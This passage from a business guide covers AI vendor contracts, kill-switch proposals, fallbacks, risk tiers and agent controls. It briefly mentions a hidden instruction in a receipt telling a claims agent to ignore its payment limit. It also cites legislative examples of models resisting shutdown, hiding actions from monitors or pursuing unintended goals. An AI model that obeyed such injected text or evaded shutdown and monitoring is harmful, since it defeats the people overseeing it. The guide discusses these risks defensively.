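### Where the retailer's chain breaks

The furniture retailer's only contract is with the software company that sells it the chatbot. That company can answer only some of the retailer's questions, because it depends on the model's developer and perhaps a cloud provider.

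| The retailer's question | The software company | The developer | Where the chain breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does the chatbot pay wrong refunds? | Can test this | Doesn't know | The vendor's tests may not use the retailer's refund policy |
| What weaknesses does the model have? | Can pass on the published report | Knows the most | Unpublished results stay with the developer |
| Who can read customers' messages? | Knows about its own staff | Knows about its own staff | A cloud provider may hold the messages |
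| Has the model changed? | Knows if the developer announces it | Knows | The developer owes the retailer no notice |
| Has something gone wrong? | Knows about its own incidents | Knows about the model's incidents | The developer's notice goes to the software company |

If the model is Claude, the 48-hour promise that Anthropic publishes online is to the software company, not the retailer. Anthropic's *How do I view and sign your Data Processing Addendum (DPA)?* explains that when a business uses Claude through another company's platform, that platform's terms govern its use.

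Restrictions from an AI developer reach a software vendor's customers much more reliably than protections do. Anthropic's usage policy binds the software company and everyone who uses its product, and the software company must warn those users not to rely on the model's factual statements without checking them. The retailer is therefore bound by the developer's rules through its vendor, but it gets the developer's incident notices only if its own contract provides for them.

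The delays add up too. If the developer discovers on Monday morning that the retailer's customer data has leaked, and uses its full 48 hours, the software company hears on Wednesday morning. If the software company's contract with the retailer allows another 72 hours, the retailer may not hear until Saturday morning, five days after the discovery. A clause requiring the software company to pass on any supplier's notice within 24 hours would bring that forward to Thursday morning.

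A cloud provider adds another company to the supply chain. Under Anthropic's terms, it isn't responsible for the platforms of cloud companies that resell its models. When Amazon or Google hosts the model, Anthropic normally has no access to customers' conversations, except for the Covered Models mentioned above. This is good for privacy, but it also means Anthropic usually can't explain what went wrong in a particular chat. Somebody also has to check the suppliers further down the chain. OpenAI said in 2024 that its security team formally assesses all its third parties, and the retailer should ask whether its software company does anything similar.

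The liability gap is the most expensive. Suppose the retailer pays $60,000 a year for the chatbot, and a fault in the model exposes order histories and costs the retailer $300,000. If the software company has copied the developers' usual limit of 12 months' fees, it owes the retailer at most $60,000. The retailer has no contract with the developer under which to claim the other $240,000.

The software company could try to recover the money from the developer, but its claim is also capped. If it paid the developer $500,000 over the past year and the same fault cost each of its 40 customers $300,000, the customers' losses would total $12 million. The company could normally recover at most $500,000, about 4% of that.

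No contract will close this gap completely. The retailer can ask for a separate, higher limit for data breaches, and for proof that the software company has enough insurance to cover it. It can also reduce the possible loss by giving the chatbot access to less data, which doesn't require anyone else's agreement.

### When the buyer is small

Few retailers can negotiate with a large AI developer. Anthropic can change most of its standard terms by posting the new ones 30 days in advance, and a small customer's only real choice is to accept them or leave.

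But the retailer's contract is with the software company, which may be small itself and want the sale. The retailer should begin with requests that are easy for the vendor to grant, such as the name of the model, notice of changes and a promise not to train on its data. A higher liability limit is harder to get because it could be expensive for the vendor. The retailer should make these requests before it signs. Sweeney (2026), in *Why enterprise AI buyers must demand proof before signing*, warns that after signing, a buyer is asking its vendor for a favor.

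Small buyers may also benefit from what large buyers demand. Dion Hinchcliffe told CIO Dive that even a voluntary federal review of models could speed up purchases from vendors with mature governance and slower, more predictable releases. If banks insist on advance notice of model changes, a software company may find it easier to give every customer the same notice. This would help small buyers who use the same product as the banks, but they probably wouldn't get the terms that a large bank negotiates privately.

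### When the paperwork is better than the product

Questionnaires favor vendors that are good at filling them in. Business Matters' *The AI Questions Your Clients Are About to Start Asking You* (2026) reports that small firms are unprepared for a new AI section in supplier questionnaires. A large vendor can give the form to its compliance department, while a ten-person company with a more reliable chatbot may leave half of it blank. Any vendor can also now use a language model to write 200 fluent answers in an afternoon, so a buyer can learn very little from how fluent the answers are.

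It helps to ask vendors fewer questions and to request something concrete with each answer, such as last month's test results. A small vendor that tests its product can send these as easily as a large one can, but a vendor that doesn't test can't make up for it with good writing. The buyer also needs someone to read the answers, which is another reason to keep the list short.

### Testing what the vendor says

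Vendors' claims are hard to verify from documents, and marketing makes this worse. Sweeney cites Gartner's warning about "agent washing", in which vendors rebrand existing chatbots and automation tools as AI agents. A demonstration isn't enough to verify the claims either, because the vendor chooses the examples. *The questions every buyer needs to ask an AI vendor* (Sandle, 2026) recommends judging a system by how reliably it works on "an ordinary Tuesday afternoon" with imperfect data.

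A pilot can show this if the retailer designs it. The retailer could take 300 real refund requests from the past year, remove the customers' names, and keep the misspellings, missing order numbers and angry messages. It should record how often its own staff got those requests wrong, because a chatbot that gets 2% of them wrong may be an improvement. Sweeney recommends agreeing on such a baseline before launch, along with written measures of success and a named person inside the company who is responsible.

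Even if the chatbot makes no mistakes in 300 requests, its true error rate could be as high as about 1%. Dividing three by the number of trials gives roughly this upper limit, at 95% confidence. For a retailer with 5,000 refund requests a month, that could mean 50 wrong decisions a month. The pilot also tests only the current model, so the retailer should keep the 300 requests and rerun them after each change.

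The retailer should get written consent from the software company, and ask it to check the developer's rules, before running tests that try to trick the chatbot. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement prohibits customers and their users from bypassing its safety measures, so a tester who tries to do so on the retailer's behalf might breach it.

Sweeney also wants vendors to accept contracts that tie part of their payment to agreed results. This gives a vendor a reason to make only promises it can keep, but a poorly chosen measure can reward failure. If the retailer pays for each conversation that ends without a human employee, the vendor earns money whenever a frustrated customer gives up. Paying for refunds that an employee still finds correct a month later would be slower but much better. Sweeney's main example is an eye-care practice where administrative overhead fell by 35% within 60 days. It shows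 that a narrow project with trained staff can work, but it doesn't test whether payment by results makes vendors more honest.

Businesses that can't afford a thorough test can share one. A SOC 2 report already works this way, since one auditor's examination serves all of a vendor's customers. Ten retailers that use the same chatbot could split a $40,000 test and pay $4,000 each. The shared test would cover the features they have in common, and could check, for example, whether the chatbot reveals one shopper's order to another. Each retailer would still have to test how the chatbot handles its own refund policy.

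Some vendors will refuse a pilot, a shared test and any promise about model changes. The retailer can still buy a chatbot from such a vendor to answer questions about opening hours, but shouldn't let it issue refunds.

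## Preparing for a model to be changed, withdrawn or shut down

A retailer can lose the model behind its refund agent even if the agent is well tested and the contract is good. Safety rules add to this risk, because stopping a dangerous model also cuts off customers who use it for harmless tasks. Lehane wrote that OpenAI's preparedness framework requires the company to halt systems it can't safeguard, and that the company has done so before, but he did not promise customers any warning. Lawmakers have also proposed powers to force a shutdown.

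### Four ways to lose a model

Developers usually retire a model because they have a newer one. They usually announce the date in advance, so the retailer's main job is to test the replacement before then. Test results from the old model are a poor guide to the new one, even if the new one is better overall.

A developer may also pause a model voluntarily because it has found a safety problem. Many pauses won't affect customers. When OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra, for example, it hadn't yet released the model. Withdrawing a released model is much more disruptive, and it could happen within hours. The developer may still offer an older version, but that helps the retailer only if its software company can switch back to it.

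A government order could be just as sudden. The developer would have little room to negotiate, and an order might cover the older versions too.

The fourth possibility is that a government or a large customer excludes the supplier. The model keeps running, but some businesses can no longer use it for some or all of their work. A clause requiring notice of model changes helps with a retirement and sometimes with a pause, but not with an exclusion, because the developer hasn't changed the model.

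### Who could order a shutdown

None of the American proposals for a shutdown power was law in early December 2026.

| Measure | Who could order what | Status | Notice to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to restrict or shut down a model | Pending in the House on 2 October | After the order, where practicable |
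| California Executive Order N-9-26 | Nobody yet; experts were to study a shutdown requirement | Issued 18 September | None |
| California's November recommendations | State officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency | Not law | Not mentioned in the governor's summary |
| Oregon Executive Order 26-26 | Nobody yet; the state was to assess a kill-switch requirement | In force since 23 September | None |

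The federal bill is the most detailed. The 13 July draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary act only after deciding, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind is unintended behavior that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The other kinds, which require no damage, include a model interfering with a lawful instruction to shut it down, hiding its actions from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

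Read literally, the last of these could cover a refund agent that starts inventing its own discounts. The main protection against that reading is the requirement that any order be proportionate to the incident. The draft also excludes anything that happens during structured testing. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) notes that lawmakers cited July's break-in at Hugging Face to support the bill. It isn't clear that the break-in would count, though, because it began in a test.

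The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at cloud prices. It applies only to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology and offer it to others. A company that operates a product that includes such a system can qualify even if it didn't develop the system. A very large software vendor could therefore receive an order, but the furniture retailer would never earn that much from its chatbot.

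A company under an order would have to tell users about it, and how it might affect them, only "to the extent practicable", so the retailer might first learn of the order when its chatbot stopped replying. Only the company under the order could appeal. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to decide, with silence counting as a refusal. The order would stay in force in the meantime. The draft sets no limit on how long an order can last. The penalty for defying one is up to $20 million a day, so a developer is very unlikely to keep a model running to help its customers.

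The details of the AI Emergency Button Act are much less clear. TechTarget reported on 2 October that the bill had recently been introduced in the Senate, but its article linked to a House bill, H.R. 10567, so it was probably introduced in the House. A business should read the bill before assuming anything about who could order a shutdown or whether customers would get notice.

#### California and Oregon

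Newsom's order of 18 September asked experts to consider a shutoff alongside independent audits, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. It did not require a shutoff. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) named four advisers five days after the order. One proposal before them was to place independent assessors inside frontier AI companies.

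The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes recommendations, released on 18 November, that companies prepare verified ways to shut down their models and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown. *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters story in Lost Coast Outpost, adds that the state's power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system itself. If California adopts this design, customers will probably see more voluntary pauses than state orders, because developers would rather choose how to withdraw their own models.

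Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law". Wolffe (2026), in *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws*, reported on 2 December that Newsom planned another order the following week so that state agencies could start preparing.

Oregon's order sets standards for the AI that the state's executive branch buys and uses, according to Porter (2026) in *Gov. Tina Kotek orders new AI safety standards for Oregon state agencies*. Whole Community News' *Oregon executive order advances AI safety, oversight* (2026) reports that the state's chief information officer has 90 days, until 22 December, to propose how to carry out the order. TechTarget describes the idea as a contract kill switch. Such a contract term would affect companies that sell to the state, but it wouldn't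 let Oregon turn off the retailer's chatbot.

### Whether a kill switch fits how models run

TechTarget reported that many experts think mandates like these do not match the way AI models operate. A popular model runs as many copies in many data centers, some of which belong to cloud companies that resell access to it. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it whatever its developer does. Suddenly stopping a model can itself cause harm if a hospital or bank depends on it, a concern Bailey raised for the Deployer Council.

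The bill's sponsors can reasonably answer part of this objection. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a capability to throttle, suspend or shut down a system, so the "switch" is a range of measures. Developers can already cut off a customer who doesn't pay, and cutting off every customer at once is technically similar. The objection is therefore fairly weak for models that customers reach over the internet, but it remains strong for open-weight models, because nobody can recall a copy that is already on someone else's server.

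The draft only partly deals with sudden stops. The Secretary must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and whether to require gentler steps, such as moving customers to a backup system or an earlier version, but doesn't have to require those steps.

Andreas Cleve, who runs the healthcare AI company Corti, told TechTarget that existing industry regulators could oversee specific applications of AI instead. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, already evaluates technologies by their risks and intended use. If a regulator acted against one unsafe medical product, a retailer's chatbot that used the same model would not be affected. This approach would work less well if the danger came from the model itself, for example if it could break into other companies' systems.

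### When a customer excludes the supplier

The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk shows how a business can lose access to a model that still works. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) traces the dispute to Anthropic's request for assurances that Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October.

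The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), explains that the appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

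A contractor can no longer safely use Claude in its work for the Pentagon. What else it has to change depends on its contracts. Suppose the furniture retailer also supplies desks to an Army base. If its contract rules out Claude only for Pentagon work, the retailer can keep a Claude-based chatbot on its public website but can't use Claude to prepare the Army's invoices. If the contract rules out Claude anywhere in the business, the retailer has to remove the chatbot too. It should ask the contracting officer to confirm in writing which rule applies. It should also check the software it buys from other vendors, since some of it may run on Claude without the vendor disclosing it.

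The contractor may also have to keep paying for a product it can't use. A clause that lets it cancel if a government customer prohibits the model would solve this.

The court's reasoning could apply to developers other than Anthropic, because most that host their own models can change them after a customer has started using them. Other buyers may disagree with it, though. American Bazaar reported that California, which was trying to keep its AI policy independent of Washington's, would consider its own certifications for AI vendors. A company that sells to both governments may need to keep a different model for each.

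### Gartner's case for AI disaster recovery

A model can also become unavailable for reasons unrelated to the political push for safety rules. In September 2026, The Register reported that Gartner considered the leading AI vendors not ready for enterprise use. Gartner's concerns included models' short lifespans and liability, and it proposed that businesses prepare for what it called AI disaster recovery.

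The concern about lifespans seems right. A retailer can run the same accounting software for many years, but it has to retest its chatbot whenever the developer retires a model. The concern about liability is also fair, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms cap what they are liable for. But "not enterprise-ready" is too sweeping to guide purchases, since a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours can be down for a week without doing much damage.

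Disaster recovery normally means restoring a company's computer systems after a fire or a cyberattack, often from a backup copy. A business that rents a model over the internet has no copy of it to restore, so it has to bring in a different model, which will respond somewhat differently to the same instructions. It can still back up everything around the model, including the refund policy, the written instructions, the connections to its order system, and the test cases from its pilot.

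Sweeney makes a similar argument from an older case. In 2011 a major database supplier stopped developing software for a server platform on which many companies ran their most critical systems. Those customers had contracts but no alternative ready. Sweeney argues that having an alternative limits the damage as it happens, whereas a contract provides compensation afterwards. She therefore recommends that buyers insist on clear export formats and products that can move between cloud providers, and keep critical suppliers' continuity plans on their own list of risks.

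### An illustrative ten-day outage

The following figures are assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

The furniture retailer's chatbot handles 1,200 customer contacts a day. The retailer's employees are busy with other contacts, but they can take on another 300 a day by working overtime. One morning the model is no longer available, and the retailer needs ten days to set up and test a replacement.

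During the outage, employees answer 300 of the 1,200 contacts that arrive each day, so the backlog grows by 900 a day and reaches 9,000 after ten days. The new chatbot can then handle the 1,200 new contacts each day, while the employees clear the backlog. At 300 a day, this takes another 30 days, so the backlog is gone 40 days after the outage began. In practice, some customers would give up and others would write repeatedly, so the real backlog could be smaller or larger.

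If the retailer had a tested replacement that it could start in one day, the backlog would be 900, and the employees would clear it in three days.

The retailer could also take a much cheaper step and prepare a web page with its opening hours and an order-tracking link. If half of the chatbot's contacts are simple questions about opening hours or order status, only 600 contacts a day would then need a person. The backlog after ten days would be 3,000, and clearing it would take ten days instead of thirty.

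### Choosing a fallback

The retailer's three main alternatives are to keep a second vendor on standby, to keep an open-weight model ready to run on servers it controls, or to have its employees do the work. The costs below are also assumptions, including $6 for each contact an employee handles.

| Fallback | Set-up cost | Yearly upkeep | Days without a chatbot | Staff cost of one outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
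| Second vendor | $30,000 | $12,000 | 1 | $7,200 |
| Open-weight model | $48,000 | $20,000 | 2 | $14,400 |
| Manual work | None | None | 10 | $72,000 |

With the set-up cost spread over three years, the second vendor costs $22,000 a year and saves $64,800 in staff costs in each ten-day outage, so it is worth buying if the retailer expects such an outage at least about once every three years. The open-weight model costs $36,000 a year and saves $57,600 per outage, so it is worth the money if the retailer expects one at least about every 19 months.

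With the web page in place, manual work during an outage costs only $36,000, and the second vendor pays for itself only if the chatbot fails about every 18 months. These sums leave out lost sales. If each late reply also cost the retailer $5 in canceled orders, one outage in about five years would justify the second vendor for a retailer without the web page. A retailer that isn't sure how often to expect an outage should probably build the web page first and see how much of the problem is left.

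A second vendor won't help in a shutdown if its product runs on the same developer's model, so besides considering cost, the retailer has to ask whose model the vendor uses. The retailer also has to read the vendor's terms on customer data before an emergency, because there will be no time to negotiate them during one.

An open-weight model on the retailer's own servers is the best protection against a developer's pause, because the developer can't withdraw it. Lehane also wrote that open models suit some customers who need to run AI locally. But the retailer, or a contractor it pays, would have to fix security flaws and keep the servers working. That would be hard for a business that uses the model only for a chatbot, and much easier for a bank that already runs its own data centers.

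Manual work needs no new technology, but it needs people who remember how to do it. If the retailer has let the chatbot handle refunds for two years and has dismissed the employees who used to handle them, it won't have the staff to work the overtime in the example. The table also leaves out the cost of keeping a few people in practice.

For a bank that uses AI to recommend loan decisions, it may be safest to have loan officers review applications manually for the first few days. A different model may weigh an application differently, and the bank needs the new vendor's documentation before it can properly give the explanations Colorado will require. Loan officers would be slower, but they could explain their own decisions.

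A fallback can do less than the original. The retailer could let a standby chatbot answer questions and look up orders but send every refund request to an employee. The chatbot would then need less testing and do less harm if it behaved unexpectedly.

Whatever the retailer chooses, it should practice switching to its fallback. Once a quarter, on a quiet afternoon, it could turn off the main chatbot, start the fallback, and run the 300 old refund requests from its pilot through the standby model. The first attempt will probably reveal a simple problem, such as an expired password, which is much better to find then than during the holiday season.

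## Sorting AI uses by risk and controlling AI agents

Few businesses can afford a pilot, a negotiated contract and a tested fallback for every AI tool they use. The risk tiers Kornutick recommended, each with its own controls, help them decide which uses need that work. An insurer might let any employee tidy meeting notes with AI, but require tests, spending limits and a named owner before an AI agent can pay claims.

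The risk tier, like a business's legal duties, depends much more on the use than on the model. A simple scoring formula that wrongly rejects several hundred loan applicants does far more harm than a frontier model that drafts a party invitation. The capability-based rules that Lehane wants suit developers, who can't foresee everything customers will do with a model, whereas a deployer knows or can find out what it uses the model for.

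Capability matters once a business gives a model tools. A more capable agent can do more with the same access, including things its owner never intended, as happened in the break-ins during developers' tests in 2026.

### From a list of uses to a set of controls

A business can sort its uses in six steps:

1. List every AI use, including those nobody approved.
2. Name an owner for each use.
3. Score the use on whom it affects, whether mistakes can be undone, what data it handles and how much it does alone.
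4. Assign a tier.
5. Attach the controls that the tier requires.
6. Repeat the tests and check the score whenever the model, the data or the permissions change.

The list is hard to make because employees adopt free tools and vendors add AI to software the business already has. Insurance-Canada.ca's *Gartner Identifies Critical GenAI Blind Spots That CIOs Must Urgently Address* (2025) reports Gartner's prediction that by 2030 more than 40% of enterprises will have security or compliance incidents linked to unauthorized "shadow AI". Nobody can check that forecast yet, but businesses can follow Gartner's advice with little effort by auditing regularly for such tools and asking about AI when they assess any online software.

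Invoices are a good place to start, although some companies don't track their AI spending well. Between January and April, Gartner (2026) surveyed 1,303 people at organizations with at least $50 million in revenue, and about 11% of the organizations did not know what their function had spent on AI in 2025. Free tools produce no invoices, so the insurer should also ask employees what they use and promise not to punish anyone who answers. Otherwise, an employee who has been pasting claim files into a free chatbot won't admit it. The list should include the audit team's own use of AI. In a webinar poll by Gartner (2026), 93% of audit leaders reported some use of AI, while 60% of audit functions had no formal strategy for it.

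The owner should be someone who understands the work and has the authority to stop the tool. If the claims department buys an agent, the head of claims is a better owner than the IT department, which can't judge whether a payment was right. According to Gartner's *CIO Planning for 2027* (2026), 73% of companies have no plans for rules on who owns technology and its costs, and companies develop an average of 15.3% of their technology outside central IT.

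For the third step, the insurer could give each use one to three points on four questions.

| Question | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom can a mistake hurt? | Only the business | Customers, in minor ways | Customers' money, cover or rights |
| Can someone undo it? | Yes, before it has any effect | Yes, afterward and with effort | Not fully |
| What data does the tool handle? | Nothing confidential | Ordinary customer or company data | Health or detailed financial records |
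| How much does it do alone? | A person checks every output | It answers people without a check | It moves money or changes records |

A total of 4 to 6 puts the use in the low tier, 7 to 9 in the medium tier and 10 to 12 in the high tier. These cut-offs are arbitrary, and so is giving the four scores equal weight. A use can also pose a serious risk without reaching the high tier. A tool that advises an underwriter to refuse people life insurance would score 3 for the people it can hurt, 2 for how hard the harm is to undo, 3 for data and 1 for autonomy. That total of 9 would put it in the medium tier, though a wrong refusal could leave a family without money. The insurer therefore needs an extra rule that puts any use that could help refuse someone insurance, credit or a job in the high tier, whatever its total. These uses are also the most likely to trigger direct duties under laws like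 Colorado's.

| Tier | Controls |
|---|---|
| Low | An approved tool, rules on confidential data and a yearly review |
| Medium | Also tests before launch, monthly checks on a sample of outputs, and new tests after a model change |
| High | Also limits on what the tool can do, a tested way to stop it, a fallback, and a person who can correct its decisions |

Owners may score their own AI uses low because a low score means less work, so someone from another department should confirm each score. Putting every use in the high tier to be safe is also a mistake. Campus Technology's *Gartner Marks Enterprise Move from AI Experiments to AI Engineering* (2026) relays Gartner's warning that overly restrictive processes can slow innovation. Such processes can also drive employees back to free tools that nobody monitors.

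Some evidence suggests the review step is worthwhile. Thailand4's *Gartner Survey Finds Regular AI System Assessments Triple the Likelihood* (2025) describes a survey of 360 respondents at organizations with at least 250 employees. Organizations that regularly assessed their AI systems were more than three times as likely to report high value from generative AI. This is only a correlation, and companies already good at using AI may be the ones that have the resources for regular assessments.

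### An insurer's four uses

Suppose a travel insurer has four AI uses on its list. Employees use AI to draft emails to customers and read each draft before sending it. Programmers use a coding assistant and review its suggestions. A chatbot on the website answers customers' questions about their policies. An agent approves claims of up to $500 without human review and sends all other claims to an employee.

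| Use | People | Undoing | Data | Autonomy | Total | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting emails | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | Low |
| Coding assistant | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 | Low |
| Customer chatbot | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | Medium |
| Claims agent | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 11 | High |

The claims agent scores 3 for data because travel claims often include medical reports. Few people would dispute the result for the emails, but a reasonable scorer could disagree with each of the other three.

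The coding assistant's score applies only if the assistant is limited to making suggestions. Many coding tools can now change software and release it. If the insurer lets the assistant update the program that calculates premiums, one error could overcharge thousands of customers. The scores for people and autonomy would both rise to 3, and the total would rise to 10. The insurer should list suggesting changes and making them as separate uses, even if the same product does both.

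The chatbot's tier is harder to decide. If the chatbot wrongly tells a customer that the policy doesn't cover a missed connection, the customer may never file a claim, so nobody at the insurer would learn of the mistake or correct it. A scorer who thinks this is likely would give 3 for people and 3 for undoing, for a total of 10. The medium tier is reasonable if the insurer changes the chatbot so that it quotes the relevant clause, invites the customer to file a claim anyway and never says that a claim will fail.

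The high tier is safer for the claims agent until the insurer has compared how often the agent sends different groups of customers to an employee instead of paying them right away. The agent can't refuse anyone, but it could still treat some customers much worse than others. For example, it might pay customers within a minute if they write fluent English and send most of the others to an employee, who takes three weeks. The head of claims might argue for a lower score, with 1 for people and a total of 9, because the agent's worst mistake is to overpay, which hurts only the insurer, but that score leaves out the harm to customers who have to wait.

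The scores are useful mainly because they make people have these conversations. Two people who both call the chatbot "medium risk" may be imagining different failures, and they probably won't notice until one of them has to justify a score.

### What NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 prove

The insurer can base some of this work on the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, first published in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and groups the work under four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, including naming owners. "Map" covers the purpose and setting of each use, "Measure" covers tests and scores, and "Manage" covers controls and what to do when something fails.

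NIST leaves each organization to decide how much risk it will accept, so two insurers can both follow the framework and put the same chatbot in different tiers. Because NIST doesn't certify anyone, a vendor that says it is "aligned with NIST" may have a thorough program or may have done very little, and a buyer still needs its test results. Following the framework can help legally in some places, for instance as part of a defense under the Texas AI law.

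The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews an organization uses to manage its AI. The standard also requires a company to assess how its AI systems could affect people and society. An outside body can audit a company against the standard and certify it, which is not possible with NIST's framework.

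The certificate is evidence that the company had a working process for managing AI at the time of the audit. It doesn't prove that a particular chatbot gives correct answers, because the auditor doesn't test every product's output. It also may not cover the product a buyer is interested in. A software company could get a certificate for its research department and leave out its claims software, so the buyer should read the scope printed on the certificate.

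NIST's framework is the better place for a small insurer to start because it is free and the insurer can adopt just the parts it needs. Certification makes more sense for a vendor whose customers keep asking for it.

### Controls for agents

An agent needs more controls than a chatbot because it can act before anyone reads what it wrote. Gartner (2026) argued in May that companies will fail with agents if they govern them all the same way, and proposed matching the controls to how independently each agent acts. Security Point Break (2026), a security news site, summarized the controls for each level of independence. The table adds examples from the insurer's claims department.

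| What the agent does | Example | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Observes | Flags claims that have waited a week | Limited data access, authentication, logs and basic tests |
| Advises | Suggests how much to pay | Also accuracy checks and safeguards against automation bias |
| Acts with approval | Prepares a payment that an employee releases | Also meaningful human review |
| Acts alone | Pays claims of up to $500 | Also monitoring, rollback, circuit breakers, enforced limits and a named owner |

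People tend to accept a computer's suggestions without thinking about them, which is known as automation bias. An agent that only advises can therefore still do a lot of harm, so Gartner's levels can't replace the risk tiers. The agent that advises on life insurance is at the second level but belongs in the high tier.

#### Permissions and identity

The most reliable control is to give the agent only the access it needs. The claims agent has to read claims and policies and send payments of up to $500. It doesn't need to change a customer's bank details, read personnel files or send email outside the company. The payment software should enforce the $500 limit. If the limit appears only in the agent's written instructions, a claimant might get around it by uploading a receipt with a hidden instruction to ignore the limit.

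The agent should also have its own account. If it logs in as a claims handler, the records will list its approvals as the handler's, and the company can't cut off the agent without locking the handler out too. Nathan Hill, Gartner's chief of research, recommends in *Weak AI governance will lead to business-critical service disruptions* (Davison, 2026) that companies immediately list their active agents and register each as a "non-human identity" in the system that manages logins.

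#### Approval before irreversible actions

AI agents should need a person's approval before taking irreversible actions, such as deleting a claim file or sending medical records to another company. Most companies already seem to want this. *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 77% hesitate to let AI act without human approval.

Requiring approval for everything would be a mistake, however. If the insurer handles 2,000 small claims a month and an employee spends three minutes on each, the reviews take 100 hours. An employee who also has other work will soon click "approve" after a few seconds. IT Pro's *'One-size-fits-all' agent governance sets enterprises up to fail* reports Gartner's warning that approvals can degrade under time pressure or fatigue and create "a false sense of safety".

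The insurer could measure how well its approvals work by putting 20 deliberately wrong claims into the queue each month and counting how many the employee stops. If the employee stops only 8, the approval step catches 40% of such errors, and the insurer should send that employee fewer, more important claims.

#### Logs

A log should record what the agent read, which tools it used, what it changed and which version of the model was running. Hill also wants companies to track an agent's chain of reasoning to understand why it acted. That helps investigators, but a model's written reasoning doesn't always accurately describe how it reached a decision, so the record of actions is better evidence if the two disagree.

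Someone also has to use the log to judge the quality of the agent's work. *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 62% of IT professionals use agents to diagnose outages, while 56% can't measure the quality of the agents' output. An insurer can do better by having an experienced claims handler review 50 randomly chosen payments made by the agent each month, before seeing the agent's reasons for them.

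#### A tested way to stop the agent

A circuit breaker stops an agent automatically when it crosses a set limit. Suppose the claims agent normally pays 2,000 claims a month averaging $300, or about $20,000 a day, and the insurer sets the breaker at $30,000 a day. On Friday at 6 p.m. a fraudster finds wording that always gets a $500 claim approved and submits one a minute. Without a breaker, the agent would pay 3,600 false claims, totaling $1.8 million, by 6 a.m. on Monday. The breaker would stop it within an hour, after it had paid the fraudster at most $30,000.

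The breaker has to work outside the agent, by blocking its account or payments, because the agent might misread an instruction to stop, as it might any other message. Once tripped, the breaker should also stay tripped until a person resets it. If it reset automatically at midnight, the fraudster could collect up to another $30,000 on Saturday and again on Sunday.

People also need a manual switch for problems that don't show up in the payment totals. The insurer should test both on a quiet day, check that half-finished claims don't disappear, and confirm that employees can take over. Hill warns that companies have less freedom to switch agents off as they come to depend on them. An insurer with no other way to pay claims may hesitate for hours before stopping a faulty agent.

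### How common incidents and controls are

Most of the recent figures on agents come from Gartner, where Kornutick also works. Gartner sells research and advice on the problems these figures describe, so it benefits if companies find them alarming. That doesn't make the figures wrong, but it does make the exact questions Gartner asked important.

Gartner surveyed 298 infrastructure and operations leaders in the United States and the United Kingdom in June and July 2026, and Davison reports that 95% of their organizations had faced at least one agent-related incident in the previous 12 months. Davison's article doesn't define "incident", so the figure could include an agent that froze for ten minutes as well as one that deleted a customer database. It also doesn't give the number of incidents per company or the damage they did. The respondents run servers and networks, where agents have wide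 technical access, so the result doesn't transfer easily to a retailer with one chatbot.

In the same survey, 70% of the leaders believed their agents operated within safe boundaries, so at least 65% must have had an incident and still considered their agents safe. They may be complacent, or most of the incidents may have been trivial.

The answers about controls are more useful because they are more specific. Only 15% had automatic circuit breakers to stop runaway errors or endless loops. The finding that 57% of leaders called their own governance weak is harder to interpret, since a careful company may judge itself more strictly than a careless one. Gartner also predicts that by 2028, 40% of infrastructure organizations scaling AI without strong governance will suffer a disruption that stops critical business, but the article doesn't explain how Gartner reached that figure.

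In the second quarter of 2026, Gartner surveyed a broader group of more than 2,000 chief information officers (CIOs) and technology executives. *AI risk is rising faster than AI value* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 71% expected to deploy agents within 12 months and 21% had governance for them in place. The 71% probably includes companies that already had agents, because *CIO Planning for 2027* gives 37% with agents deployed and another 34% planning them, which add up to 71%. If the figures come from the same survey, the fairer comparison is between 21% and 37%. At least 16% of organizations would then be running agents without governance, or more than four in ten of those with agents.

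| Respondents | Date | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 360 IT application leaders | 2025 | 13% thought they had the right governance for agents |
| 353 data and AI leaders | November–December 2025 | 44% had financial controls on AI |
| Over 2,000 CIOs and technology executives | April–June 2026 | 21% had governance for agents |
| 298 infrastructure leaders | June–July 2026 | 15% had automatic circuit breakers |
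| 303 CIOs and IT risk leaders | July–September 2026 | 25% of CIOs aligned technology and business risk |

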